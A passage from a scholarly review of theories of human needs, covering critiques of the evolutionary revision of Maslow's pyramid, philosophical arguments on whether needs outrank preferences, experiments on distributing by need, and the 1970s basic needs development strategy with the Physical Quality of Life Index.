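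The first premise also casts doubt on whether status is a distinct need. In their account, status helped people by bringing them favours, resources and, for men, mates. If working through status means that self-actualization is not distinct, it is unclear why status is distinct when it works through resources and mates. They could reply that status has its own triggers, such as a lack of respect from others, but then they would have to check whether self-actualization does too.

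### The commentaries and the reply

The journal published four commentaries with the article, and none rejected the evolutionary approach. Peterson and Park (2010), in *What Happened to Self-Actualization?*, thought it premature to reduce self-actualization to status and reproduction. Kesebir, Graham and Oishi (2010), in *A Theory of Human Needs Should Be Human-Centered, Not Animal-Centered*, objected that the framework left out what is unique to humans, especially culture's power to shape what people want. They thought a theory of how genes and culture evolved together would be more promising. Lyubomirsky and Boehm (2010), in *Human Motives, Happiness, and the Puzzle of Parenthood*, argued that fulfilling the motives makes people happy, but saw parenthood as a conspicuous exception. Ackerman and Bargh (2010), in *The Purpose-Driven Life*, largely supported the framework and discussed how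 it could help researchers study conflicts between goals.

In their reply, *Pyramid Power*, Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues (2010) set two tests for including a need in the list. It must have had a clear link to reproduction for a substantial part of human evolution, and there must be a strong case that it is relevant to everybody. They thought self-actualization failed both, because the concept is too fuzzy to connect with reproduction and may appeal mainly to people in Western, individualistic societies. They did not see parents' unhappiness as a problem for the list, because parenting, like peeling potatoes, can be unenjoyable at the time and rewarding later, when the child brings home a good school report or dinner is ready.

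The reply is less convincing about meaning and wisdom, which some commentators wanted to include. Schaller and colleagues say that making sense of the world helps people satisfy every other need, and that even young children try to do it. This suggests that the desire for meaning passes both tests. They exclude it because it makes no *unique* contribution to reproduction, which is a third test and also their main reason for excluding self-actualization.

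### Surveys of social motives

In 2016, Rebecca Neel, Kenrick and two colleagues published the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a questionnaire of 66 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It leaves out physiological needs, adds disease avoidance, and widens parenting to care for relatives in general. In the original sample of 1,560 people recruited online, interest in finding a mate declined with age. Neel and colleagues also reported many links between the motives and people's personalities and circumstances. Moshkforoush reproduced only between a third and a half of the effect sizes in *Correlations of Fundamental Social Motives with Personality Measures and Life History Variables*, according to FORRT's replication database entry *Individual differences in fundamental social motives*.

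In *Family Matters* (2020), Ko, Pick and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 7,296 people in 27 countries. In every country, people rated caring for family and keeping a partner above finding a new partner. Across the whole sample, family care scored 1.62 standard deviations above mate seeking, which is very large by the standards of psychology. This figure comes from a 2021 correction, which the researchers issued after finding coding errors in the Spanish data. Even single people rated family care about one standard deviation above mate seeking. The result surprised the researchers, some of whom had spent years studying sexual attraction.

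The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. It is easy to agree that "caring for family members is important to me", but one mate-seeking statement describes spending a lot of time thinking of ways to meet dating partners. Ko and colleagues found the same pattern when 3,214 adults ranked short, neutral descriptions of the goals. However, those adults averaged 47 years old, came from a pool of people interested in life coaching, and were mostly women with partners or children.

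Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, published answers from 15,915 people, whom they surveyed either before the COVID-19 pandemic or during its first year. The average scores were:

| Motive | 2016–2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a partner | 5.69 | 5.73 |
| Caring for family | 5.66 | 5.70 |
| Caring for one's children | 5.37 | 5.76 |
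| Belonging to groups | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Status | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Self-protection | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| Concern about exclusion | 4.47 | 4.44 |
| Independence from friends | 4.32 | 4.40 |
| Disease avoidance | 4.02 | 4.61 |
| Concern about a breakup | 3.60 | 3.23 |
| Finding a mate | 3.41 | 3.23 |

Family care scored above mate seeking in every country in both periods. The earlier answers do not independently support Ko and colleagues' findings, because they cover all 27 countries in that study and seem to come from the same project. Both periods also relied on convenience samples rather than representative ones, with many students and paid online workers.

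Disease avoidance rose in 17 of the 19 countries that Pick and colleagues surveyed in both periods, although it hardly changed in China and Thailand. This fits the claim that current threats make a motive more prominent, but almost any theory would predict that people worry more about infection in a pandemic.

The surveys show that people in many countries recognise these motives in themselves, but the surveys cannot establish why the motives evolved or that there are seven. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* starts from a rival evolutionary list, and its analysis of questionnaire answers supports distinguishing a motive to attract partners from both lust and love.

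Jaimie Krems, Kenrick and Neel studied self-actualization more directly. They asked 565 people what they would be doing if they were realising their full potential, and then how far their answers reflected each motive. Status came first, which Kenrick and Krems (2018), in *Well-Being, Self-Actualization, and Fundamental Motives*, present as preliminary support for their approach. But people could choose only from the evolutionary list, which had no option for mastery or creativity. Someone who imagined finishing a novel might have picked status because no other option was closer.

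### Whether evolved motives are good for people

Natural selection favours whatever spreads an individual's genes, which may not be good for the individual. Schaller and colleagues write that "people are essentially vehicles for genes". By that standard, a salmon that dies after spawning has done well. We therefore can't assume that the revised list is a list of goods.

Traits that spread genes often benefit the individual too, because ancestors had to stay alive to reproduce. Hunger and fear, for example, mostly protect the people who feel them. Genetic and individual benefits diverge more easily for needs higher up the pyramid. Kenrick and colleagues observe that people who never drink when they are thirsty will die, whereas people can feel strong attraction, not have sex, and survive. Selection also did not favor lasting contentment. Kenrick and Krems point out that an ancestor who had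 just caught several fish would have done better to start worrying about a leaking roof than to sit back and enjoy the catch.

Surveys do not settle whether the motives on the revised list are needs. Ko and colleagues describe a sample of 263 people in which those who cared more about family were somewhat more satisfied with life (a correlation of 0.22), while those keener to find a mate were less satisfied (−0.22) and more depressed (0.31). But the questionnaire measures how much people want something, and people who badly want a partner often don't have one, so their unhappiness may well come from being alone.

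Status seeking can spread even if it benefits few of the people who do it. In an invented example, ten cautious men raise two children each, for a total of 20. Ten other men have inherited a taste for dangerous contests over rank. One wins and raises twelve children, five raise two each, and four die young without any. The competitive men have 22 children in total, so their taste for contests will tend to spread, even though nine of them gained nothing from it and four of those nine died. Kenrick and colleagues think that men are often more willing than women to take physical and social risks for status because status gives them access to mates.

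Not everyone can have high rank, but everyone can be treated with respect, which is also closer to what Tay and Diener asked about when they found a link with positive feelings. So respect is a more plausible universal requirement than status, even if the drive for status is just as universal.

Parenting is a harder case for the list. Suppose a woman decided not to have children, has never regretted it, and enjoys her work and her friends. In evolutionary terms she has failed at what the whole pyramid is for, unless she has helped her relatives raise their children, but it is hard to say what serious harm she has suffered. A man who longs for children and cannot have them may be very badly off, but he differs from her in what he wants, and a universal need is not supposed to depend on that. The social motives surveys provide no evidence on this point, because people without children skipped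 the questions about caring for them.

Kenrick and colleagues stress that the top of their pyramid is about looking after others, so a defender could argue that everyone needs someone to care for and that children are one satisfier of that need among several. This may be true, but the claim needs evidence about how people fare when they have nobody to care for. The evolutionary argument does not provide that evidence, because a friend or a dog does not carry one's genes.

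Kenrick himself does not seem to judge lives by the pyramid. According to Krueger (2022), in *Suburban Gloss*, a book Kenrick wrote with Lundberg-Kenrick names Oseola McCarty, an altruistic woman who had no children, as a role model for a fulfilling life, rather than Genghis Khan, who was very successful at passing on his genes. Krueger argues that the book partly commits the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of thinking that something is good because it is natural, since selfish and exploitative behaviour also comes from evolved motives. McCarty seems a sensible choice, but the reasons for choosing her have to come from outside the theory.

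Parenting belongs in a theory of requirements as something that children need, since a baby will die if nobody looks after it. An adult may come to no harm from having no baby to look after.

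## Whether needs have a stronger claim than preferences

Even a complete and correct list of human needs would not explain why anyone should help people get what they need before helping them get what they want. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although the monument matters more to the man than his diet, Scanlon denies that his claim to help building it is as strong as a claim to help getting enough to eat.

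Many people would agree that needs have a stronger claim than preferences, but it is hard to say why. Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims *subjective* if it depends only on what those people prefer, and *objective* otherwise. If someone wants help building a monument more than he wants food, a subjective standard would put the monument first. Scanlon thinks that such standards conflict sharply with our intuitions and that people seem to use objective ones instead, but he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

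An argument that needs have a stronger claim than preferences can easily become circular. Someone might say that food is more urgent because people need it, and that they need it because they come to serious harm without it. They would then have to explain why hunger is a serious harm if the ruin of a man's life's work is not. If they answer that hunger is the kind of thing other people ought to relieve, they are assuming the point in dispute.

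Scanlon considered avoiding this circle by defining an objective standard as one that people with very different preferences can all accept when they make demands on one another. A neighbour who does not believe in the man's god has no reason of her own to value the monument, but she knows why he has to eat. However, this definition makes urgency depend on what people happen to have in common, so the monument might also become urgent in a village where everybody worships the same god.

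### Which needs take priority

Few philosophers think every need outranks every want. David Wiggins, in "Claims of Need" (1985), gives special importance to absolute needs. By his definition, a person needs *x* absolutely if and only if "he will be harmed if he goes without x", and this remains true under "whatever morally and socially acceptable variation it is possible to envisage" within "the relevant time span".

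The clause about harm excludes things that a person would only be sorry to miss. Under the clause about variation, a person does not need something absolutely if she could escape the harm in some other way. A villager who would lose her job without a car does not absolutely need one if a bus could take her to work. But the alternative has to be acceptable. A frail man could manage without a paid carer if the state forced his neighbours to look after him for nothing, but that would be wrong, so it does not count against his need. The time span matters because circumstances take time to change. If there is no bus, the villager needs the car this month, but she may not need it over ten years, because the council could start a bus route.

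According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wiggins also distinguishes how grave a harm is from how urgent it is. A child who misses years of school may suffer a grave harm, but nobody has to act within the hour. For Wiggins, the needs that matter morally are *vital* needs, where going without would cause grave harm, the need is hard to change, and hardly anything else could meet it. A diabetic's need for insulin meets all three conditions.

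In "Necessity and Desire" (1984), Harry Frankfurt stated the principle that when one person needs something that another wants but does not need, it is morally better, other things being equal, to meet the need. If a wheelchair user needs the only vacant ground-floor flat and another applicant wants it for the garden, the principle favours the wheelchair user.

Frankfurt adds the condition that the person must come to harm without the thing for reasons outside their control. A need has no special force if it exists only because of a desire the person could give up. An amateur photographer who needs a darkroom, for example, could take up another hobby. But this condition may not rule out the monument. Frankfurt gives moral weight to needs that come from desires people cannot get rid of, and a devout man may be no more able to abandon his god than an addict is to stop craving a drug. It would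 also be insulting to offer him treatment for his devotion.

David Braybrooke wanted a list that governments could use. In *Meeting Needs* (1987), he asks what people must have to carry out four roles: citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list covers a life-supporting environment, food, water, exercise and rest, companionship, education, social acceptance, sexual activity, recreation, and freedom from harassment and constant fear. For each item, a society sets a minimum standard of provision. Needs take priority until everyone reaches the standard, after which decisions can follow people's preferences.

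Braybrooke distinguishes these *course-of-life* needs, which people typically have whatever their projects, from *adventitious* needs, which come with a particular project. The monument builder's need for stone is adventitious, so it does not go on the list however much he cares about it. The list does not require anyone to become a parent, since people need only a genuine choice about taking on each role. But what a worker or a citizen must have varies between societies, so the minimum standards have to vary too, even if the headings stay the same. For example, an office worker today needs to be able to read, but a farm labourer in 1300 did not.

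### The argument for priority

The case for putting needs first has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who go without something they vitally need come to serious harm.
2. People who go without something they only want may be disappointed, but do not come to serious harm.
3. Other things being equal, anyone who can help has a stronger reason to prevent serious harm than to prevent disappointment.
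4. So, other things being equal, vital needs have a stronger claim to help than mere wants.

Brian Barry's objection, that needs derive all their force from the ends they serve, applies here because the stronger claim of needs seems to rest entirely on harm. We could drop the word "need" and tell people to prevent serious harm first. A defender of the priority of needs can accept this. Fletcher distinguishes *moderate* needs theorists, who think that some needs are especially important, from *ambitious* ones, who also think that need is morally fundamental and that nobody can explain it in other terms. The priority argument requires only the moderate view, because some needs can rightly come first even if need is not morally fundamental.

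McLeod and colleagues reject Barry's objection outright. They argue that an absolute need matters because the being that has it matters, not because it serves some further end. This explains why a child's hunger gives others a reason to act while a car's lack of petrol does not. But it leaves unexplained why needs outrank wishes, because a child's wishes also matter only because the child does.

The premise that disappointed people do not come to serious harm is more doubtful, since the monument builder may be heartbroken. McLeod and colleagues would reply that distress is not the same as harm. They want to work out when the state may restrict some people's freedom in order to protect others, and if shock or offence counted as harm, the state would have a reason to suppress almost any unpopular opinion. On their account, harm is damage to an organism's body or to its ability to meet its needs.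 For citizens, it also includes damage to their ability to judge what is just and to form their own idea of a good life. The builder's grief would count as harm only if it did such damage, for example by leaving him unable to look after himself.

Their account draws a clear line between needs and wants, but it leaves little room for some serious losses. If a man gives forty years to a monument and then sees it collapse, the loss matters more to him than a month of poor meals would, and many people would say it was the worse harm. *Human Rights and the Minimally Good Life* makes some room for such losses. On this view, people need whatever will enable them to live a minimally good life, which includes being able to make and carry out some significant plans, but not every plan they value. The man could say that he needs enough time and freedom for some project of his own, but he could not demand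 help with the monument.

Robert Goodin and James Griffin objected that a small need can matter less than a large want. In Griffin's example, a group of scholars must choose between extending their library and buying exercise equipment. Exercise is good for their health, so the equipment seems to meet a need, while the library serves an aim that few other people share. Yet it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment if they would much rather have the books.

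The example shows that needs do not always come first, but it does not refute the argument about vital needs. The scholars can go for a walk, so they do not vitally need the equipment. They are also choosing between two benefits for themselves, and people may reasonably risk their own health for something they love. It would be different if they asked a city to pay for the library with money meant for its only dialysis unit, because other people would then be harmed.

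The phrase "other things being equal" also limits the conclusion, which does not settle whether a city should close a library that thousands enjoy in order to protect one resident from a moderate harm. Needs and wants also do not always compete. In *Need, greed and Mark Twain's cat*, Culyer objects that contrasting "need" with "greed" wrongly suggests that satisfying one means neglecting the other. Money that people spend on concerts, for instance, also pays musicians' rent. Frankfurt's principle avoids this problem because it applies only when two people seek the same thing.

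### Needs that could absorb everything

Critics also worry that meeting needs could take unlimited resources. Some patients need dialysis or an organ transplant, and new treatments that could prolong or improve life will keep appearing. If every medical need came before every want, a country might have to spend all its spare money on health care before it could build a theatre. The problem is far worse if people also have to meet the needs of strangers abroad.

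The usual reply is that a need can have great weight without having absolute priority. How much others must do may depend on what they can afford, how heavy the burden is, and how they are related to the person in need. This is sensible, but it leaves open when other considerations outweigh needs. In 2002, Roger Crisp defended the view that a benefit counts for more if the person who receives it is worse off. Even then, relieving enough minor headaches could outweigh giving one patient a kidney. Crisp therefore sets a threshold and considers trivial needs only if resources are left over, but he admits that the key question is where the threshold should be.

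Ronald Dworkin suggested another way to set a limit. He imagined people buying health insurance without knowing which illnesses they would get. They would pay for cover for some treatments, but they would not spend everything they had on cover for very expensive ones, because they would want money for other things. Dworkin thought the state should provide the cover that most of them would choose. This would stop medical needs from absorbing all of society's resources, but only by letting people's preferences decide how much priority needs have.

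Giving needs priority over wants also does not settle how to share something among people who all need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with two hungry people, one of whom is 1,000 kilocalories a day short of an adequate diet and the other 500 short, with only 600 kilocalories to divide between them.

| Rule | Person 1,000 short | Person 500 short |
|---|---|---|
| Share in proportion to need | Gets 400, still 600 short | Gets 200, still 300 short |
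| Leave both equally short | Gets 550, still 450 short | Gets 50, still 450 short |

"To each according to need" can mean several different rules. Suppose two people must share 600 kilocalories, which is not enough for both, and one is short of twice as much food as the other. Sharing in proportion to need leaves the hungrier person still twice as far from an adequate diet as the other. Leaving both equally short seems fairer here, but in a hospital it could mean giving nearly everything to very ill patients whom treatment can hardly help. A third rule is to reduce total unmet need as much as possible. If both bodies use food equally well, any division of the 600 kilocalories satisfies this rule, as long as neither person gets more than they are short of. If one body uses food better, the rule favours that person.

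### Who decides what people need

If people can be wrong about their own needs, officials may claim to know better. An outsider who put needs first would also overrule Griffin's scholars about their own lives. Other critics fear that people who rely on the state to identify and meet their needs will become passive, and Adam Smith thought that nothing corrupts the mind as much as dependency.

Defenders reply that people in need can help decide what their needs are and how to meet them. Braybrooke's theory and Doyal and Gough's both give them a part in those decisions. A need is also a reason to offer something rather than to force it on anyone, so others can owe a hunger striker food without having a right to make him eat.

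This is a good answer to the fear of compulsion, but someone still has to choose what to offer. If a council gives out food parcels, it has made part of the monument builder's decision for him. If it gives him enough cash for a decent diet, he may buy stone and go hungry. A defender of needs can accept this and say that the man's need determines how much others owe him, while he decides how to spend it. But if he buys stone, taxpayers who would have refused to help with the monument will have paid for part of it.

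The man may also come back hungry next month. *Luck egalitarians*, who think nobody should be worse off than others except through their own choices, would say he has had his share. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson called this view harsh because it abandons people who have been careless. Food parcels would avoid the dilemma, but only by limiting his choice.

### Preferences shaped by hardship

*Adaptive preferences*, which have shrunk or shifted to fit bad circumstances, are a problem for basing claims on preferences, even though doing so may seem to avoid paternalism. Maslow's unemployed man who wants nothing more than enough to eat is one example. Another is a woman from a village that has never sent girls to school, who says she doesn't want an education. If only preferences count, nobody owes her a school, and a government could improve matters by persuading people to expect less. On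 a theory of needs as requirements, her need for education does not depend on whether she wants it.

Preference theorists often reply that only informed preferences count, meaning those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. This reply works when the problem is ignorance. For example, villagers who lack iodine would presumably want it if they understood what it does for their children.

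Information may not be enough to change an adaptive preference. A woman may know exactly what schools teach and what educated women earn, but have decided long ago that such things are not for people like her. The theorist could ask instead what she would want if she had grown up in better conditions. But the theorist then has to say what those conditions are, and if they include enough food, safety, schooling and freedom from fear, they are already close to a list of needs.

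Scanlon's case raises a different problem, because the monument builder may have had a comfortable childhood and know all about malnutrition. His preference is then informed and free of adaptation, so it should count in full. A preference theorist could reply that nearly everyone, if informed, would put food before monuments, and that governments should treat food as more urgent because they cannot measure how strongly each person wants things. This is a good practical reason to rely on a list of needs, but the reply implies that if officials could verify how much the man wanted the monument, his claim to stone might be as strong as another person's claim to food. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must think that something other than preference makes a claim strong.

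However, adapting to hardship is not always a mistake. A keen hiker who loses the use of her legs may come to care less about mountains and more about music, and this seems wise. A need theorist who dismissed her new preferences as adaptive would be paternalistic. It is better to look for separate evidence of harm, such as poor health or an inability to manage everyday life, than to assume that people who want less than others are badly off.

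### How people divide things in experiments

Scanlon relied on an intuition that needs and preferences differ, and researchers have tested how widely people share it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, argue that we should test theories of just distribution against people's moral judgements, much as we test other theories against evidence. A philosopher who appeals to "our intuitions" should at least find out whether others have them, although an intuition that everyone shares could still be a prejudice.

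*Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) describes surveys that asked people how to divide goods fairly, such as 12 grapefruit between Jones and Smith. When one needed more grapefruit than the other, most people divided the fruit in proportion to need, so if Smith needed twice as many, he would get eight and Jones four. People gave more grapefruit to someone whose body got less benefit from each one, but fewer to someone who got less pleasure from each. This difference fits Scanlon's view that needs and preferences create different kinds of claim.

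A research group based in Hamburg has since studied need and fairness in detail, and Bernhard Kittel and Stefan Traub collected its work in *Priority of Needs?* (2024). In a related study, Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023), in *Winter is coming*, asked Germans about people who were short of firewood for different reasons. A first group of 100 rated how much each person needed the wood, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (absolutely):

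| Reason for needing the wood | Average rating |
|---|---|
| To avoid a life-threatening illness | 6.83 |
| To avoid feeling cold | 5.99 |
| To take part in the community's social life | 4.05 |
| To use an art studio | 3.30 |

Another 200 people divided 1,000 logs between two of these characters at a time. When each had chopped 500 logs, the character at risk of illness received about 766 and the artist 234. When the character at risk had chopped only 200 and the artist 800, the character at risk still received about 700.

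Bauer and colleagues treat the studio as an example of a need for autonomy, but it is much more like Scanlon's monument than like Doyal and Gough's ability to make informed choices. The low rating therefore does not show that people care little about autonomy in Doyal and Gough's sense. The division of the logs also tests priority, because participants knew there was only about enough wood to fully meet one person's need. If they had given survival absolute priority, they would have given the artist nothing. On average, they gave survival much more weight but still left the artist nearly a quarter of the wood, at some risk to the other person's life.

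Bauer and Romann, in *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, found a weaker response to need among 400 Germans. Both characters had chopped 500 logs, but one usually needed more because a metabolic disease required him to keep his home warmer. His share of the total need ranged from 50 to 90 per cent and averaged 70, but he received only 58 or 59 per cent of the logs. People therefore chose a division between an equal split and a split proportional to need, slightly closer to the equal one.

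They gave him less if he had caused the disease by smoking against his doctor's advice, but still more than half. This is a compromise between luck egalitarians, who would not compensate him for the results of his own choice, and critics such as Anderson. It also made no significant difference whether both characters needed the wood to survive or to heat an art studio. Each participant in this study saw only one kind of need, whereas those in the earlier study saw all four, so people may rank kinds of need only when they have to compare them.

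Other studies tested whether people see a sharp line where needs end. In Weiss, Bauer and Traub (2017), *Needs as reference points*, participants judged how just it was for the state to leave someone in housing of varying quality. Their ratings rose as the housing improved and kept rising, but more slowly, once it met the person's need. Bauer (2025), in *Hot Off The Press*, similarly summarises the later studies as showing that people judge fairness by degrees and use the level of need as a reference point. This fits better with the view that needs have extra weight than with the view that nothing above the minimum matters.

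Participants in all these studies gave up nothing by being generous. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020), in *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, point out that most evidence about sharing by need comes from what people say is fair rather than from what they do. They therefore assigned different levels of need to members of small groups in a laboratory and had them divide resources. *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* (2024) reports that when group members could see one another's needs, those with the greatest needs did better and some with smaller needs did worse, but those with the most influence over the decision were hardly affected. According to scilog, outsiders also found it harder to assert their claims. The needs in these experiments were targets invented by the researchers, not real deprivation, but the results suggest that who gives up resources to meet a need depends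 partly on power.

People can favour dividing things by need without thinking that the word "need" implies a duty. Pölzler, Tomabechi and Hannikainen (2023), in *Broad, subjective, relative*, asked 149 British and American adults to judge imaginary cases, and scored their support for claims about basic needs from −3 to +3. On average, participants agreed that people can be mistaken about their basic needs (+0.68) and that needs are not just a kind of preference (+0.48), but rejected the claim that basic needs impose obligations on others (−1.28). However, the question was whether someone could still have a basic need if nobody had to meet it. A participant could say yes, thinking of a starving castaway nobody can reach, and still believe that anyone able to reach the castaway ought to bring food.

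## Basic needs as a goal of development policy

Someone who doubts that every need creates a duty may still think governments should make sure nobody goes hungry. In the 1970s, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, and the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, tried to base development policy on this idea. They wanted governments to set minimum levels of food, shelter, water, health and schooling, and to bring everyone up to those levels within about a generation instead of waiting for economic growth to do it.

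These planners treated needs as requirements. Emmerij (2010), in *The Basic Needs Development Strategy*, traces the idea to Maslow and roughly equates basic needs with the bottom level of his hierarchy. But the policy did not depend on Maslow's claims about motivation.

### Why growth did not seem enough

Early development economists did not regard growth as an end in itself. Streeten, Burki and colleagues (1981), in *First Things First*, say that some expected markets to spread the benefits, while others expected governments to tax those who gained and help the poor. A third group thought the poor would have to wait while their country built up its industry. Between 1950 and 1975, income per head in developing countries other than China rose by 3 per cent a year. Yet by the World Bank's count, some 750 million people were still below a poverty line based on nutrition when the book appeared.

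The ILO first tried to promote jobs. Before its 1976 conference, Emmerij, who ran its World Employment Programme, estimated that 300 million people in developing countries, excluding China, were unemployed or underemployed. But the ILO's country missions found that the very poor could not afford to be unemployed. They worked long hours as street traders, casual labourers or small farmers and earned very little.

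Other economists proposed giving the poor a larger share of future growth. In one simulation that Streeten and colleagues cite, a government invested 2 per cent of national income on behalf of the poor every year for 25 years. After 40 years, this had raised the consumption of the poorest 40 per cent by only 23 per cent. The simulation left out productivity gains from better health and schooling, so it probably understated the benefit.

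Streeten and colleagues agreed that poor people needed higher incomes, but thought income was not enough. A family cannot buy schooling if there is no school, and many old, ill and disabled people cannot earn. Men often get more of the food than women and children, so a child can go hungry in a household that has enough. More controversially, they argued that people do not always spend extra money on what they need, as when they switch from coarse grains to less nutritious polished rice. This argument will worry anyone who objects to officials overriding people's own priorities.

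The basic needs case for providing particular goods and services directly rests on two assumptions. The first is that extra resources matter much less if they do not go towards basic needs. The second is that governments lose less to waste and to better-off people when they target particular needs than when they try to raise incomes generally. This is questionable, because the World Bank's own studies found that most public services did not reach the poorest fifth of the population.

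### The ILO's list and its target date

The ILO set out its proposals in *Employment, Growth and Basic Needs*, a report for the World Employment Conference of June 1976. Delegations from 121 countries attended, and each included representatives of government, employers and workers. They adopted a declaration, which the Overseas Development Institute's *Basic Needs* (1978) quotes, that divides basic needs into two groups:

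- a family's minimum private consumption, which includes adequate food, shelter and clothing, and some household equipment and furniture
- essential services for the community, such as safe drinking water, sanitation, public transport, health care, education and cultural facilities

The delegates also wanted people to take part in decisions that affected them and to have freely chosen employment, for both the income and the self-respect it gives. They said that basic needs would vary between countries and change over time. This makes sense for items such as furniture and public transport, which are satisfiers rather than universal needs.

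The ILO's economists worked backwards from a target date of 2000, whereas planners usually chose a growth rate and projected it forwards. The economists asked how large an economy would have to be in 2000 for even its poorest fifth to have enough food, decent housing and good schooling, and then how fast it would have to grow to reach that size.

Suppose the poorest fifth of a country need four times their present income to afford everything on the list. If their share of national income stays the same, income per head must also quadruple, which takes growth of 5.7 per cent a year for 25 years. If the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, the whole economy must grow by about 8.3 per cent a year. But if the government raises the poorest fifth's share by half, growth of about 6.6 per cent is enough.

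The ILO's actual calculations gave similar results. Emmerij reports that most countries would have needed growth of well over 8 per cent a year, which was unrealistic by the standards of the time, but only 6 per cent if they redistributed part of the new income. Even 6 per cent would more than quadruple an economy in 25 years, so the strategy still relied heavily on growth.

### The Physical Quality of Life Index

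Income per head was a poor guide to whether countries were meeting basic needs. Streeten and colleagues found that in 1970 it explained only 28 per cent of the variation in life expectancy among developing countries. The best-known alternative was the Physical Quality of Life Index (PQLI). Morris David Morris developed it at the Overseas Development Council, an American research organisation, and described it in full in a 1979 book. The index combines life expectancy at age one, infant mortality and adult literacy. Nearly all countries already reported these figures, according to the encyclopedia entry *Physical Quality of Life Index*.

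Sumanasekera, in *Measuring the Regional Variation of the Quality of Life in Sri Lanka*, gives the formula. If *e* is life expectancy at age one, *m* is the number of infant deaths per 1,000 births and *l* is the percentage of adults who can read and write, then:

PQLI = [(*e* − 38)/0.39 + (229 − *m*)/2.22 + *l*] / 3

Each of the three parts runs from 0, the worst figure for any country since 1950, to 100, the best that Morris expected by the end of the century. The scale for life expectancy therefore runs from 38 to 77 years, and the scale for infant mortality from 229 deaths down to 7.

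Here is the calculation for two invented countries, one of which is ten times as rich as the other:

| | Poorer country | Score | Richer country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $200 | – | $2,000 | – |
| Life expectancy at age one | 67 | 74 | 58 | 51 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 45 | 83 | 118 | 50 |
| Adult literacy (%) | 78 | 78 | 40 | 40 |
| PQLI | | 78 | | 47 |

Countries with similar incomes could score very differently on the Physical Quality of Life Index (PQLI). In Morris's figures for the early 1970s, Sri Lanka had a PQLI of 82 and an income of $179 per head. The average PQLI for 42 low-income countries was 40, with only slightly lower income per head, while 38 high-income countries averaged 92 with $4,404 per head. The Indian state of Kerala scored 68 and India as a whole 43, although Kerala was slightly poorer.

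Sumanasekera calculated the index for men and women separately. In 1921, Sri Lankan men scored 25 and women 12, but by 1971 both scored nearly 80. Scores rose fastest between 1946 and 1953, when the government was eradicating malaria. Districts still differed widely in 1971, when Jaffna scored 88 and Nuwara Eliya, a district of tea estates, scored 64.

Streeten and colleagues objected that Morris had no good reason to give the three parts of his index equal weight. In his formula, one percentage point of literacy counts for as much as 2.22 infant deaths per 1,000 births, so in a country with a million births a year, a one-point rise in literacy would offset 2,220 more infant deaths. Streeten and colleagues thought life expectancy would be a better single measure, because food, water, sanitation and medicine all affect it, but they admitted that a long life can be miserable. Neither life expectancy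 nor Morris's index shows whether people have any say in decisions, which the ILO's delegates had also wanted.

Morris was still defending the index in the 1990s. According to Brown University, he argued that it measures how effectively countries improve lives rather than how much they spend. The United States spent more on health per person than any other country, yet at least 22 countries had lower infant and child mortality in 1993. This is a good reason to look at results, but it supports publishing the three figures separately as much as combining them.

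### Suspicion among poorer countries

In the 1970s, poorer countries campaigned for a New International Economic Order, with better prices for their commodities, easier access to rich countries' markets and debt relief. Many of their governments suspected that rich countries were promoting basic needs to distract from these demands. The Overseas Development Institute reports that they also feared interference in their domestic politics and pressure to accept outdated technology.

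Poorer countries had some reason to be suspicious of the basic needs approach. Streeten and colleagues acknowledge that some donors had misused it, and they list cutting aid and keeping out manufactured exports among the abuses that poorer countries feared. Poorer countries also had a strong case for more outside help. Streeten and colleagues estimate that ending world poverty by 2000 would take only 2 to 3 per cent of world income a year, but about 15 per cent of national income in the very poor countries where most of the poor lived.

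Governments that opposed the basic needs approach in international negotiations often pursued its aims at home. India's draft plan for 1978–83 expanded its "Minimum Needs Program", which covered drinking water, elementary education, health care and rural roads. During the same period, an Indian delegate told a United Nations committee that his government strongly opposed drawing international attention to the basic needs approach. Kenya and the Philippines also planned to spend a larger share of their budgets on social services. Suspicion of the approach did a lot to discredit it in international negotiations, but does not explain why governments would have given up its aims at home.

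### Goods and recipients

Critics also said that the approach reduced development to delivering goods to passive people. Streeten and colleagues describe one version as "count, cost, and deliver", in which planners count the deprived, work out the cost of what they lack and send it to them. They thought this was not enough, because a zoo or a well-run prison can supply food, shelter and medical care without meeting basic human needs. Those needs also include self-determination, security and a sense of purpose.

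This answers the charge in principle, but in practice planners had targets for calories and clean water, while the Overseas Development Institute found that hardly anyone could say how the public would take part in choosing needs and setting standards. The economist Amartya Sen made the related criticism that what matters is what people can do and be rather than the goods they have, and this influenced the approach's successors. His criticism is less likely to explain why governments cut spending on clinics and schools, since people need both to do much else.

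### The cost to growth

The British government was among those that feared spending on basic needs would take money from investment and slow growth. Streeten and colleagues tested this with data on 83 countries. The twelve that grew fastest between 1960 and 1977 had started with an average life expectancy of 61, compared with 48 for the whole sample. Even after allowing for income, their life expectancy was 5.6 years higher than expected.

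The twelve countries whose life expectancy was highest for their income grew by an average of 4.0 per cent a year, compared with 2.4 per cent for the sample. Five of them, including Taiwan and South Korea, were also among the twelve fastest growers. Excluding the twelve fastest growers, the seven left in the group grew by about 2.5 per cent a year and the rest of the sample by about 1.8 per cent.

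These figures count against the claim that meeting basic needs usually slows growth. They do not prove that good health speeds up growth, because competent government or land reform could produce both better health and faster growth. Sri Lanka is the hardest case for supporters of the basic needs approach, since its people lived 22.5 years longer than expected for its income but its economy grew by only 1.9 per cent a year. Even there, a study by Paul Isenman suggested that spending on basic needs had not held growth back. The fear of slower growth may have put some donors off, but the evidence for it was weak.

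### Debt and structural adjustment

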